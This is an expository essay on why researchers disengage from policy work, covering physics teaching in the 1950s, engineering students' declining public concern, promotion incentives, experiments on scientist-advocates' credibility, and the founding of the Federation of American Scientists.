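Quantum mechanics predicts the behaviour of atoms with great accuracy, but physicists have argued since the 1920s about what its equations mean. In the 1930s, this debate was part of physics teaching. Nearly a fifth of J. Robert Oppenheimer's lecture notes at Berkeley covered conceptual problems, such as what it means for a theory to give only probabilities, and examiners at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) asked students to discuss the nature of observation. By the 1950s, most of this material had disappeared from courses and exams. In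 1953, a Caltech student who had prepared from notes on earlier exams complained that his work on paradoxes had been useless because the examiners wanted standard calculations.

Kaiser traces the change to class sizes. Oppenheimer taught about two dozen students at a time, whereas courses for first-year graduate students in the mid-1950s typically had forty to sixty, and those at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had over a hundred. Kaiser could compare departments because they grew at different times. Where enrolment was three times as high, the share of teaching time spent on conceptual puzzles was about a fifth as large.

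The explanation is mostly practical. A lecturer can discuss the meaning of probability with twelve people but not easily with a hundred, and a calculation is much quicker to mark than an essay. The textbooks changed as well. Between 1949 and 1979 American physicists published 33 quantum mechanics textbooks for first-year graduate students, and only about one in ten of the books' 6,261 homework problems required any discussion in words.

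Crowded graduate programs even affected who could stay in the profession. In the early 1950s Berkeley dismissed a young theorist even though it considered his research and teaching more than adequate. His work on quantum field theory was too hard to divide into thesis topics for the department's more than two hundred graduate students.

Military funding can't easily explain why large and small classes differed in the same years, because it was nearly universal. According to Kaiser (2020), in *Cold War Classroom*, the armed forces supplied 96% of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954. Sponsors like these might well prefer people who can calculate to people who worry about the meaning of probability. But Lothar Nordheim, who had worked on the atomic bomb and was about to join the hydrogen bomb project, taught quantum mechanics to a dozen students at Duke University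 in 1950 and spent much of the course on the subject's conceptual puzzles. Military demand probably mattered more indirectly, by helping to fill the classrooms.

The strongest evidence for Kaiser's explanation is that the change partly reversed when student numbers fell. Demand for physicists collapsed around 1970, and *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts* reports that the number of new physics doctorates fell from a peak of 1,600 a year to about 1,000 by the end of the decade. Stanford's physics department admitted 37 graduate students in 1969 and 16 in 1972. On an exam it gave in September 1972, 40% of the problems included short-answer or essay questions, nearly double the proportion of the previous decade. New textbooks also began to include discussion questions. Physics hadn't become less professional in those three years, so the number of students must explain much of the change in the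 1950s.

Leonard Schiff's practical textbook of 1949 went through three editions, while David Bohm's more philosophical one of 1951 was never reissued in his lifetime, although reviewers had praised both. Large classes suited Schiff's book. But this famous comparison is less reliable than it looks, because we can't know how Bohm's book would have sold if he had stayed in the United States. He had refused to name names to the House Un-American Activities Committee, and within months of publication he lost his post at Princeton and left the country.

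Kaiser measured how much physicists reflected on their own theory, not how much they worked on policy. A physicist can ignore the philosophy of quantum mechanics and still care a great deal about nuclear weapons. Hans Bethe dismissed attempts to get around the uncertainty principle with a single remark in his lectures at Cornell, yet he campaigned for arms control for decades, and many physicists of his generation joined political organizations. Still, Kaiser's findings show that a field can lose a whole type of question from its training because of class size. If a field teaches policy through essays and small seminars, rapid growth could displace those courses in the same way.

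### Engineering students and public welfare

The sociologist Erin Cech comes closer to measuring interest in public questions in *Trained to Disengage* (2010), which analysed yearly surveys of 245 students who began engineering degrees in 2003 at MIT, the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Smith College and Olin College. Smith and Olin had new programmes that emphasized ethics, so there was no obvious reason to expect indifference in this sample.

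In the surveys, students rated how important three public concerns were to a successful career, and rated them again later. They also rated how important four social goals were to them personally. Cech averaged each set of ratings into one score.

| | First year | Later survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Importance to a successful career (1–5), first and third years** | | | |
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
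| Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |
| Overall score | 4.35 | 3.89 | −0.46 |
| **Personal importance (1–4), first and fourth years** | | | |
| Improving society | 3.32 | 3.24 | −0.08 |
| Being active in the community | 2.87 | 2.68 | −0.19 |
| Promoting racial understanding | 2.59 | 2.20 | −0.39 |
| Helping others in need | 3.11 | 2.89 | −0.22 |
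| Overall score | 2.90 | 2.72 | −0.18 |

Every score fell, but the size of the fall varied widely. It was largest for students' views of what an engineering career requires and smallest for their desire to improve society. A third-year student who gives a lower score to "understanding how people use machines" may have stopped caring about users or noticed that employers rarely ask about them. The first-year career scores were also close to the maximum of five, so they had far more room to fall than to rise.

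Cech blames the degree programmes for students' loss of concern for public welfare. Students thought their programmes put much more weight on mathematics and science than on ethics, the humanities or policy. They rated the emphasis on "policy implications for engineering" at 2.91 out of 4 in the first year and 2.68 in the third, compared with over 3.7 in both years for foundations in mathematics and science. Students who saw more emphasis on ethics, humanities and policy in their first year later lost less of their concern for public welfare, though the link was weak, if statistically significant. Cech's models, which also included college and gender, explained about 4% of the variation in how far students' career views changed and about 6% for personal values.

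Cech describes this link as causal, which goes further than the data allow. Students themselves reported how much their programme emphasised ethics, and those who care about ethics may notice it more in lectures. Another of her results hints that students' concern affects what they notice. Students who came to see less emphasis on ethics in their programme tended to have higher social concern in their fourth year. Cech suggests that they were resisting the programme, but they may have been the students most alert to what was missing. The regressions also explain only why some students lost more concern than others, not whether the average would have held steady in a different kind of programme.

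The fuller version of the study, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education* (2014), reached a similar conclusion. It covered 326 students, according to Glessmer (2025), and EdTech Magazine (2013) reports that the researchers surveyed participants again 18 months after graduation. The article found that interest in public welfare did not recover among those who took engineering jobs. This suggests that the decline was not due only to exhaustion with coursework, which should have eased after graduation.

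Jesiek and Claussen also followed engineering students over time but, unlike Cech, found that their social consciousness stayed steady, while their knowledge of ethics improved modestly. The difference may come from the colleges, the period or the questions, but it means that an engineering degree does not inevitably reduce students' concern. None of these surveys counted policy work, so they don't show whether graduates with higher scores are more likely to speak to officials or write safety regulations.

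### Training or selection?

Cech's study helps to separate the effects of training from those of selection because she followed the same students over time. Those students' views changed during the study, so the fall can't be explained by who chose to enter engineering.

Self-selection may still explain part of the difference between engineers and other people. Cech had no comparison group of history or biology students, so her surveys can't show whether engineering students arrived with less concern for public welfare than their peers, or whether other students also lose some idealism by 22. If history students' concern fell just as much, the cause would be something about university or growing up, and engineering courses would have little to do with it.

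Selection can also happen when people leave a field. The 2010 analysis included only students who stayed in engineering, and Cech suggests that students who resist its culture may leave the profession later. Suppose 100 students begin a degree, half of them keen on policy, and 30 of the keen ones switch to other subjects. The share of keen students falls from 50% to 29% (20 out of 70), although nobody has changed their mind. Someone who studied only the graduates would probably attribute the low share to the curriculum.

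Training changed in physics when teachers changed the exams, and a student who had prepared for questions about paradoxes in 1953 had to adapt or fail. Departments also selected whom to keep. Berkeley dismissed a theorist because his research produced too few thesis topics, which affected what later students could learn from their professors. Training and selection can reinforce each other, because the people a department keeps design its courses.

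Desch's article counts don't follow individuals, so they can't distinguish between the possible reasons political science became more technical. Graduate school may teach political scientists to avoid policy. Or students who like policy may take jobs at policy schools, war colleges and government agencies, which leaves the ordinary departments to those who prefer models. Brodie's experience suggests a third explanation. His interests didn't change, but his department decided that they lay outside the discipline, so the field became more technical by definition. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by surveying doctoral students when they enter and following all of them for about a decade, including those who leave academia.

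The best way to keep a field engaged with policy depends on whether training or selection causes the disengagement. In a presentation of her results, Cech recommends putting ethical questions into courses considered purely technical, which makes sense if training is the cause. If the field mainly attracts people with little interest in policy, or loses those who have it, changing courses will help less than changing whom the field admits, hires and retains.

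## What policy work costs a researcher in career and credibility

A young researcher can finish her training as keen on policy as when she began and still decide that working on it is too risky professionally. Advising a ministry takes time away from writing the papers she needs to get a post. If she argues in public for a particular law, people may also start to doubt her science. Most of the evidence on harm to careers comes from promotion rules and surveys, while experiments have directly measured the harm to credibility.

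### Competition for posts

Suppose a university fills one post using only points for published papers. Luck with experiments and reviewers gives each candidate a score between 0 and 10, with every score equally likely. One candidate writes a report on drinking water for the environment ministry, so she has time for one paper fewer, which lowers her score by one point. Her chance of getting the post depends on how many people apply.

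| Candidates | No policy work | Report, no credit | Report, half a point of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 40.5% | 45.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.6% | 1.8% |

She can win only if her score before the deduction is at least 1 and no rival scores above 9. With n candidates, the probability of this is 0.9ⁿ. She is then on equal terms with the others and wins one time in n, so her overall chance is 0.9ⁿ/n instead of 1/n. The report takes the same number of hours however many rivals she has, but it lowers her chance by about a fifth with one rival and by almost nine-tenths with nineteen. If each application gave her a fresh score, she could expect to apply for about 165 posts with nineteen rivals before getting one, instead of 20.

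The maximum of 10 points exaggerates the effect, because a single point would matter less if a few stars could outscore everyone else by a wide margin. But the example shows why researchers might avoid policy work that they would all like to do. If every candidate wrote a report for a ministry, everyone would lose a point and nobody's chances would change, but a candidate whose rivals didn't write one would fall behind them. *Advocacy*, an interview study of 47 climate scientists, cites earlier research consistent with this, which found that climate scientists are often more willing to enter public debate when they see their peers doing so.

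### What promotion committees count

Real universities give public work more recognition than the university in the example. In *How significant are the public dimensions of faculty work*, Alperin, Muñoz Nieves and colleagues (2019) collected 864 documents on review, promotion and tenure from 129 universities in the United States and Canada. They searched the documents for terms related to the public and examined the words nearby. Three-quarters of the universities used the word "public" in their documents, and 64% mentioned engaging the public or a community in research.

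The universities mostly treated public work as service, which usually counts for less than research or teaching. The word "service" appeared near "public" 1,170 times, while "research" appeared near it 668 times. Some departments stated this ranking explicitly. The economics department at the University of Utah put research and teaching first and called service secondary. The physical sciences division at the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that professional service could strengthen a case for promotion but could not be the basis for one.

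By contrast, at least 90% of universities of every type listed traditional outputs such as journal articles, books and grants. Among research universities, 75% mentioned citation counts or similar measures, but only 9% mentioned impact on the public. All of the most research-intensive US universities used the word "public", and 94% also mentioned citation measures. A professor there may therefore expect the committee to look up her citations, even if her university says it values public service.

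How a department classifies a piece of work can matter more than its content. The geography and geology department at the University of Southern Mississippi counted a document written for a funding agency as applied research if it was innovative and had passed rigorous review. A ministry report with similar review might count as research there, but an afternoon explaining the same results to officials probably wouldn't.

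Alperin and colleagues measured what universities wrote down, which may differ from how committees vote. They also searched for public and community engagement in general, so their figures provide little evidence about advice to government. Still, unclear rules by themselves can discourage people. In one of the focus groups in *Public engagement*, a professor at an American university said, "I know what a publication does to my tenure file", and added that the effect of public engagement was unclear.

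The standard also seems to have risen over time. According to *The evaluation of scholarship in academic promotion and tenure processes*, most university departments in the 1980s wanted excellence in at least one of research, teaching and service. By the 2000s they expected it in all three and put the most weight on research. A professor who might have built a career on outstanding service in the 1980s would later have had to publish as well. This change came long after most disciplines had their own degrees and journals, so it is more likely than those to explain any recent fall in policy work.

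### French scientists who engage and publish more

Many scientists believe that those who do more public work publish less, as they would if it simply took time from research. *Scientists who engage with society perform better academically* (Jensen, Rouquier and colleagues, 2008) quotes a Royal Society survey that recorded the view that public engagement is for "those who are not good enough for an academic career". The belief is sometimes called the Sagan effect, after the astronomer Carl Sagan. Harvard refused him tenure and the National Academy of Sciences rejected his nomination. His biographers blame his fame for both, although he published about one peer-reviewed paper a month throughout his career.

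Jensen and colleagues tested the belief at the CNRS, France's national research organization. Its scientists report each year on their popular lectures and interviews, work with industry and voluntary teaching. The researchers compared these reports for 2004–2006 with the publication records of 3,659 scientists. They left out social scientists and high-energy physicists because the data on them were poor.

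Scientists who did popular work published 2.38 papers a year, against an average of 2.28. The difference is small, but the Sagan effect predicts the opposite. Among the sixth of scientists with the strongest citation records for their career length, 44% did some popular work, compared with 37% of the rest. Senior scientists also took part more than junior ones. Popular work isn't policy work, but these results fit poorly with Abbott's idea that professionals gain standing by keeping away from the public's problems.

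CNRS scientists who appeared in the press or on radio and television had stronger citation records than average, while those who volunteered for open days and school talks had slightly weaker ones. This doesn't show that public engagement makes anyone a better scientist. Journalists may simply call people who are already well known. Seniority could produce the same pattern, because a laboratory head has a team that keeps working while she gives an interview. When Jensen and colleagues compared scientists of the same rank, age and field, those with stronger citation records were no more likely to do popular work.

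Some people may also just have more energy. About 20% of the scientists did all three of popular work, industrial work and teaching, compared with the 14% expected if the activities were unrelated. Jensen and colleagues think outreach may also bring scientists new contacts and ideas, but they doubt this is the main explanation.

Their study has a larger gap for researchers seeking a first post. Everyone in it already had one, so a young scientist who spent too long on public lectures and failed to get hired would not appear in the data. Promotion within the CNRS is easier to study, and public engagement had a weak effect on promotion to senior posts, usually positive but rarely statistically significant. In 2005 the organization's director had asked evaluators to give popular work the same importance as science, yet the application form for a senior post gave candidates nine lines to summarize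 twenty years of popular work.

Public work was also unevenly shared among CNRS scientists. The most active 5% accounted for half of all popularization activities, while about half of the scientists did none in three years. Averages can therefore be a poor guide to what a typical scientist does, and an organization's lively public presence can depend on a few enthusiasts.

Scientists who campaign report a similar mixture of rewards and risks. *Science activism is surging*, an article by social scientists that the biochemistry society ASBMB republished, describes a survey of 2,208 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists' network. The Union is an American organization that recruits scientists who want to influence policy. Of the respondents, 22% said that activism had helped their careers and 11% said that it had harmed them, so at least two-thirds reported neither. Nonwhite scientists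 were more likely than white scientists to report benefits (31% compared with 18%) and harm (17% compared with under 10%).

The survey can't show what would happen to an average scientist who took up a cause. People who join such a network already favour political action, and anyone whose activism ended their career may have left science before the survey. Someone who now works full-time on policy might also count activism as a career benefit, even though it took her out of research.

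### Why willing scientists stay out

*Climate change engagement of scientists* (2024), the largest survey on the subject, covered 9,220 scientists in 115 countries and found that many more were willing to take part than did. The percentages below come from *How scientists can contribute to the social movements*, which compares willingness with action.

| Activity | Willing to take part | Already taking part |
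|---|---|---|
| Climate advocacy | 58% | 29% |
| Legal protest | 47% | 23% |
| Civil disobedience | 45% | 10% |

*Going Beyond Research* (Dablander, Sachisthal and colleagues, 2024) explains its survey results with a two-step model. A scientist first has to become willing to act, and may hesitate because she lacks the skills or fears repercussions or a loss of credibility. Once she is willing, she still needs time, an opportunity and a group to join. A scientist who fears for her reputation therefore needs different help from one who is willing to speak at a public meeting but has no free evenings.

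Lack of time may matter most for researchers who already want to act. *Actions speak louder than words* cites a survey of almost 2,000 British academics in which a majority blamed lack of time for not doing more. Many of them supported activism in principle but were unsure what would do the most good. Academics are also more likely to act if they know someone who is already active, which suggests a field with few visible campaigners may continue to have few.

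These surveys probably overstate willingness. Scientists who care about climate change are more likely to answer questions about it, and saying they are willing doesn't commit them to anything. The barriers are also self-reported, and "I have no time" can mean that other things matter more. But a scientist who puts her next grant application ahead of a campaign may be responding to the same kind of competition as in the invented example.

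The same survey offers some evidence that expertise does not generally keep specialists out of politics. According to *Actions speak louder than words*, climate researchers took part in twice as many civic actions on average as other scientists. They may have chosen the field because they cared about the climate, or become worried through their work.

### Paying universities for impact

The United Kingdom has gone further than the CNRS in rewarding influence outside academia. Its Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment that guides public funding for university research, counts changes to government policy as impact. Impact made up 20% of the overall result in 2014, when it was first scored, and 25% in 2021. If researchers avoid policy work because it earns them nothing, British researchers should have started doing more of it than similar researchers elsewhere.

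The REF is only a partial test of this prediction, because its funding goes to universities, which decide how to reward their staff. A department needs to submit far fewer short case studies of its impact than it has researchers, so it can do well by supporting a few people with strong links to government while everyone else concentrates on papers, which still carry much more weight in the assessment. The REF could therefore increase the total amount of policy work through division of labour, without changing most researchers' careers.

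The REF also rewards policy work only when a case study can trace its impact back to research done at the university. A toxicologist whose own experiments led to a pesticide ban could support a strong case study. If she instead spends two years on a government committee summarizing other people's experiments, her university may get little credit, although the committee may have needed the summary more than her own research.

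Case studies alone can't show whether researchers changed their behaviour. Once impact brings in money, a university has good reason to search its files for influence that nobody had recorded, so documented successes could rise without any new policy work. Better evidence would come from researchers' diaries or the promotion records of people who advised government before and after 2014. Comparisons with other countries would also help, because the REF changed the rules for all British universities at once.

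### Which fields appear in policy documents

How much a researcher gives up to do policy work also depends on whether the same work can serve both academics and officials. A health economist may publish a paper that officials can use almost unchanged, whereas a number theorist who wants to advise government probably has to do completely different work.

Policy citations give a rough measure of this difference. *Science cited in policy documents* (Fang, Dudek and colleagues, 2024) covers 18.3 million publications from 2010–2019 in the Web of Science, an index of scholarly literature. Only 3.9% of them appeared in the reference list of any document in Overton, a database of policy documents from governments, think tanks, charities and international organizations, but the rate varied greatly by field.

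| Field | Publications with a policy citation | Average policy citations for those publications |
|---|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 12.34% | 3.64 |
| Life and earth sciences | 5.96% | 2.11 |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 5.72% | 1.89 |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.93% | 1.81 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.62% | 1.44 |

All five fields have doctorates, journals and peer review, so professionalization by itself can't explain a twentyfold difference between the highest and lowest rates. Subject matter must explain much of it, because governments make decisions about schools and hospitals every week but rarely need a new theorem.

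The low figure for mathematics and computer science may partly reflect how researchers in those fields publish. Computer scientists present much of their work at conferences, and only about 0.4% of all conference papers in the study had a policy citation, compared with 4.4% of journal articles. The technical fields that use conferences most also have the fewest policy citations, so this gap doesn't prove that officials overlook conference papers. The study also counted only publications with a digital object identifier, a permanent code for finding a document online.

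Policy citations also take years to build up. By June 2020, policy documents had cited 6.5% of the papers published in 2010, compared with 0.8% of those from 2019. A young field with mostly recent papers would therefore look less relevant to policy than it is.

*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) found scholarly references in about 7.7% of the policy documents in Overton, and notes that the database covers some countries and topics much better than others. A computer scientist could also brief a parliamentary committee every Friday without adding a policy citation. The rates are therefore a better guide to where policy documents draw their evidence than to how much time researchers give to policy.

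### Drawing a line between science and politics

Colleagues may object to public advocacy even when a researcher does it in her spare time. In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary work" for the arguments scientists use to distinguish science from other activities. He observed that they change these arguments depending on which activity they are competing with. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed the practical usefulness of science when he compared it with religion, but presented it as a search for pure knowledge when he compared it with engineering. Both descriptions helped him claim authority and support for scientists.

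Scientists draw a similar boundary with politics when they say that an advocate has stopped being a scientist. In *Can Public Health Scientists and Stakeholders Perform Their Professional Duties Effectively*, Goldberg discusses a report from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The report warned that scientists who become advocates are "partisans" and "no longer neutral conveyors of scientific information", although it admitted that the line is hard to draw.

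Goldberg, a historian of medicine and public health ethicist, rejects this view. He argues that scientists' values always affect how they interpret evidence, so nobody can be as neutral as the report recommends. He also notes that public health began as a reform movement. In the 1890s the photographer Jacob Riis campaigned with his pictures of New York tenements, and the city acted. Goldberg thinks the danger is that people will do poor research to reach a conclusion they have already chosen. A colleague can check for that by examining the methods, whether or not the researcher is also an advocate.

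Goldberg's argument concerns whether advocates can do good science, but the report's warning also implies that the public will stop believing them. A scientist could be scrupulously fair and still lose the public's trust by joining a campaign. Opinion polls suggest that the public is divided. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) cites an American survey in which 51% of people wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates, including 67% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans.

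### Experiments on recommendations and endorsements

Researchers test how people react to a particular scientist by showing randomly chosen groups different versions of a statement or profile and asking how much they trust its author. People's general opinions about advocacy don't reveal these reactions.

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), by John Kotcher and colleagues. They showed 1,235 Americans a post by a fictional climate scientist about an interview he had given. In some versions he only discussed a finding or the risks of climate change, while in others he called for action or recommended a specific policy. He lost some credibility when he recommended building more nuclear plants, but not when he recommended limiting emissions from coal plants. Neither recommendation lowered trust in climate scientists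 as a group.

Thürmer and colleagues describe another experiment with a similar result. Climate scientists who suggested education campaigns in opinion articles were seen as more credible than those who only gave information. This advantage disappeared when they recommended regulation and mandatory measures. In both experiments, people seem to have reacted more to what the scientist advocated than to the advocacy itself.

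Taking sides in an election is riskier. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president, and in an experiment published in 2023, Floyd Jiusi Zhang told some Americans about the endorsement. Trump supporters who read about it trusted *Nature* much less than those who had not, and they asked for fewer of its articles on Covid-19 vaccines when Zhang offered them. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

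Readers may expect more neutrality from a journal like *Nature* than from one professor. In *Politicized Scientists* (2024), Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg asked Americans to rate invented academics whose social media posts ranged from politically neutral to strongly partisan. Respondents found the neutral academics most credible and trusted the others less the more partisan their posts were. Credibility fell most among respondents with opposing politics, but even those who shared the academics' politics did not rate partisans above neutral academics.

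### Experiments on protest

Two recent experiments on environmental scientists who protest appear to disagree. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, showed 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. Some read about a legal march and others about a blockade that ended in arrests. The article mentioned either no scientist, a scientist who endorsed the protest or a scientist who joined it.

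Trust in environmental scientists stayed the same. The data were about 38 times as likely if the scientist's role had no effect on this trust as if it had one. The evidence on trust in the individual scientist was much weaker, with a ratio of less than two. His involvement in the campaign also didn't increase opposition to drilling or donations to climate organizations.

Thürmer and colleagues found that activism can hurt a scientist's credibility. In their first experiment, 491 Americans read about a scientist who was a climate activist, attending rallies and writing to politicians, and about another who explained research in the media. Participants rated the activist as less competent (5.44 out of 7, compared with 5.65) and slightly more hypocritical, but agreed with both scientists' comments to about the same extent.

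The second experiment used a nationally representative sample of 636 people. One scientist had been arrested while blocking trains carrying natural gas or plastic goods, and the other taught and organized lectures.

| Rating | Arrested scientist | Teaching scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise (1–7) | 5.42 | 6.24 |
| Credibility of findings (0–10) | 6.71 | 8.15 |
| Hypocrisy (1–7) | 2.49 | 1.75 |
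| Trust in others studying the same subject (1–7) | 5.13 | 5.52 |

The different comparisons explain much of the disagreement. Dablander and colleagues asked about trust in the individual scientist only when he had endorsed or joined the protest, so he had taken a side in either case. Thürmer and colleagues compared an activist with someone who had not taken a side. Together, the experiments suggest that a scientist loses some trust by taking a side, but may lose little more by joining a protest he has already endorsed.

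Thürmer and colleagues may have overstated the effect of activism itself. In the first experiment, the activist said she saw no strong divide between her research and her activism, while the other scientist called himself a neutral expert. Participants may have objected to her statement more than to the rallies. They also all read about both scientists, which made the contrast hard to miss, whereas newspaper readers normally read about one scientist at a time.

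The two studies also disagree about whether a protester affects trust in other scientists. On this question, Dablander and colleagues had a proper comparison, because some participants read about a protest with no scientist involved. Their study asked about environmental scientists in general, whereas Thürmer and colleagues asked about people working on the same narrow subject as the protester. An arrest might damage trust in scientists who work on that subject without affecting trust in the wider field.

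### Who loses trust, and who pays for it

Partisan statements are the most likely to reduce trust in a scientist, mainly among people who support the other party. Policy recommendations reduce trust less, and sometimes not at all, depending on the policy. Civil disobedience seems to reduce trust more than conventional activism does, although Thürmer and colleagues compared each with a different kind of scientist.

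The loss of credibility also depends on the audience's existing attitudes. In the first experiment, participants who led greener lives or had very high trust in science did not rate the activist as significantly less competent. A scientist who speaks mostly to people like these risks little credibility, but one who needs to persuade farmers or oil workers, and whose arguments could change minds, may risk more.

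Even the larger losses are moderate. Participants still rated the arrested scientist's expertise well above the middle of the scale. Participants were also giving their first impressions of a stranger, so the results can't show how people would react to a scientist they had trusted for years, or whether the effect would last.

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, who don't sit on hiring committees. A scientist could lose credibility with voters and keep it among her colleagues, or the reverse. None of the experiments tested private advice to officials, which the public doesn't see. A researcher who prefers advice to advocacy can therefore avoid most of the loss of credibility, though advising still takes time.

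Speaking out can also damage the credibility of researchers who stayed silent. Zhang found that *Nature*'s endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in scientists in general, although most scientists had no say in it. Scientists may therefore have a reason to ask a colleague not to campaign in their name, even if they share her politics.

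## Why scientists built separate organizations for political work

When a professional society takes a political position, it does so in the name of every member, which makes the position harder to ignore than a colleague's politics, which scientists can usually overlook. In 1969, some physicists were working on missiles to shoot down other missiles, and others were campaigning against them. If the American Physical Society had voted on whether the United States should build these missiles, the losing side would have had to resign or keep paying dues to a society that publicly opposed their view.

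Kelly Moore's sociology dissertation, *Doing good while doing science* (1993), examines how American scientists got around this problem, as do her article *Organizing Integrity* (1996) and her book *Disrupting Science* (2007). In her account, political demands threatened to split the professional societies, which stayed neutral to protect their unity. Scientists who wanted to campaign therefore founded separate organizations. A physicist could join one to oppose missiles and still attend conferences with the people designing them, without the profession having to take a position.

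In her dissertation, Moore argues that scientists formed separate organizations in the 1950s and 1960s because their political commitments increasingly clashed with demands that they be objective and neutral. She also gives political reasons: dissent was becoming safer, protesters were accusing scientists of making war possible, and the left expected its members to bring politics into their work. Professional norms may therefore explain why scientists organized separately, though events outside science strongly influenced when they did so.

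### What the societies would and would not do

In *Advice and Dissent* (1974), the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel wrote that leaders of scientific societies worried that discussing political matters would polarize their members and damage science's reputation for objectivity. Most societies kept to running meetings and publishing journals.

Primack and von Hippel thought the societies were too cautious. Their main example is the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which brings together some 300 scientific and engineering societies. In 1966 the zoologist E. W. Pfeiffer began pressing it to investigate the US Army's use of herbicides in Vietnam. The leadership resisted for more than three years, during which the Army carried out most of its defoliation. The AAAS finally sent a commission, whose photographs of the damage helped to end the programme and whose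 careful report improved the association's reputation.

Scientists were often happy for their societies to do policy work that didn't require a shared opinion. In the early 1970s, members of the Biophysical Society voted ten to one for a service to connect officials and citizens' groups with scientists willing to advise them. The American Chemical Society spent four years on a pollution handbook for legislators and other lay readers, revised it at least eight times, and sold more than 50,000 copies. Members facing unemployment also wanted their societies to lobby for research money.

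The societies could therefore avoid a split without avoiding politics, and they can campaign together when their members agree. The Union of Concerned Scientists lists an open letter called "Scientific Societies Call on Congress to Save Science", which more than 40 scientific societies and organizations signed in March 2025. Few of their members were likely to object to that appeal, but a vote on a weapon would have divided many of the societies.

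### The atomic scientists' campaign

American scientists had formed a political organization before the Second World War. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) describes the American Association of Scientific Workers, which opened its first chapter in Boston in 1938 and was almost a trade union. It splintered when the Soviet Union signed a treaty with Nazi Germany and war approached. A professional society that had taken up the same causes would have risked splintering too.

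The next attempt came from scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. In April 1945 the physicist James Franck warned in a memorandum that secrecy would become intolerable if it forced scientists to choose between their consciences and their oath. Leo Szilard organized a petition against using the bomb. But according to Wang's *American Science in an Age of Anxiety*, most of their colleagues had given the consequences little thought, and Garisto reports that most at first supported the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

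Soon after the atomic bombings of Japan, scientists felt remorse and feared another nuclear war. They formed associations at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and another group around Columbia University. The Army had made it easier for them to organize by gathering researchers from across the country into a few laboratories.

On 3 October 1945 Congress received the May-Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under a commission of soldiers and civilians and made breaking its secrecy rules punishable by up to ten years in prison. The leading scientist-administrators Vannevar Bush, James Conant and J. Robert Oppenheimer endorsed it, but many of the scientists who had worked under them were furious. They wanted civilian control, freedom to publish and an international agreement on atomic weapons. The argument was fiercest at Los Alamos, where many people were loyal to Oppenheimer.

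By the end of October all four groups had agreed to send people to Washington. Wang counts about thirty scientists who took turns there between October and December. They dined with members of Congress, testified at hearings and arranged for scientists and other citizens to send lawmakers large numbers of telegrams. Most were young and came from the lower ranks of the project. William Higinbotham, who became one of the leaders, had run an electronics group at Los Alamos without a doctorate.

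In November the campaigners founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). President Truman withdrew his support for the May-Johnson bill that month. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon, by then an ally of the scientists, introduced a bill for civilian control. The Senate approved it on 1 June 1946, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

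The scientists got a civilian commission but not international control, and a spying case in February 1946 led Congress to change the bill's secrecy provisions. Historians can't easily separate the scientists' influence from that of McMahon and his staff. In the encyclopedia article *Federation of American Scientists*, Briggle calls civilian control a major success but says the federation's effect on it is difficult to assess. The scientists had at least helped get the president to abandon, within two months, a bill he had wanted passed quickly.

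Only a minority of American scientists took part. Briggle puts the whole movement at roughly 3,000 people, although about 90% of Manhattan Project scientists supported the aims of the Federation of American Scientists. The federation's *Our History* puts its membership at nearly 2,500 by 1948.

### Why the campaign faded

The federation became much more cautious while it still had most of these members. Moore writes that the government began using national security laws and programmes against scientists by 1947, and that within two years the atomic scientists' organizations had either closed or become nominally apolitical. Briggle notes that FAS members kept defending colleagues' civil liberties but asked for less say in policy.

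Campaigning would probably have declined somewhat after 1946 even without pressure. The scientists had defeated one bill and helped pass another, and they had much less influence over relations with the Soviet Union than over a vote in the Senate. They also had careers to resume. Once the bomb was finished, a young physicist could probably spend a week in Washington without falling behind, but a year later he might be at a university with crowded classes to teach and a reputation to make. Most of the campaigners went on to what Wang calls "successful but quiet careers".

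According to Primack and von Hippel, an established professor ran a research group on government or industrial contracts that came up for renewal every year, and travelled constantly to find money and publicize results. A reputation as a "controversial figure" could cost him some of that money, while private consulting for government or industry carried no such risk. Among university scientists who got involved in public questions, consultants far outnumbered independent campaigners.

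Military funding gave scientists another reason to be cautious. According to Moore, federal funding for scientific research and education grew from $50 million in 1939 to nearly $15 billion in 1970, and the Department of Defense provided most federal science funding between 1947 and 1960. Funding also drew scientists into government, where they could argue against a weapon in committee without going to the press.

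Loyalty investigations were a more direct threat. Wang argues that as the Cold War developed, it became dangerous for atomic scientists to favour cooperation with other countries and insist that there was no atomic secret to keep. David Lilienthal, a member of the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), complained in his diary that security files treated support for international control as "derogatory information". Investigators damaged the reputations of Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Condon even though loyalty committees did not find them guilty of security breaches. Some federal grants and contracts required security clearances, so an investigation could also stop a scientist's research.

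Moore cites Wang for the claim that scientists made up more than half of the people the federal government investigated between 1947 and 1954. That count can hardly include the routine loyalty checks on millions of federal employees, so it is a poor guide to an ordinary scientist's chance of being investigated. But a few famous cases could frighten many people who were never investigated.

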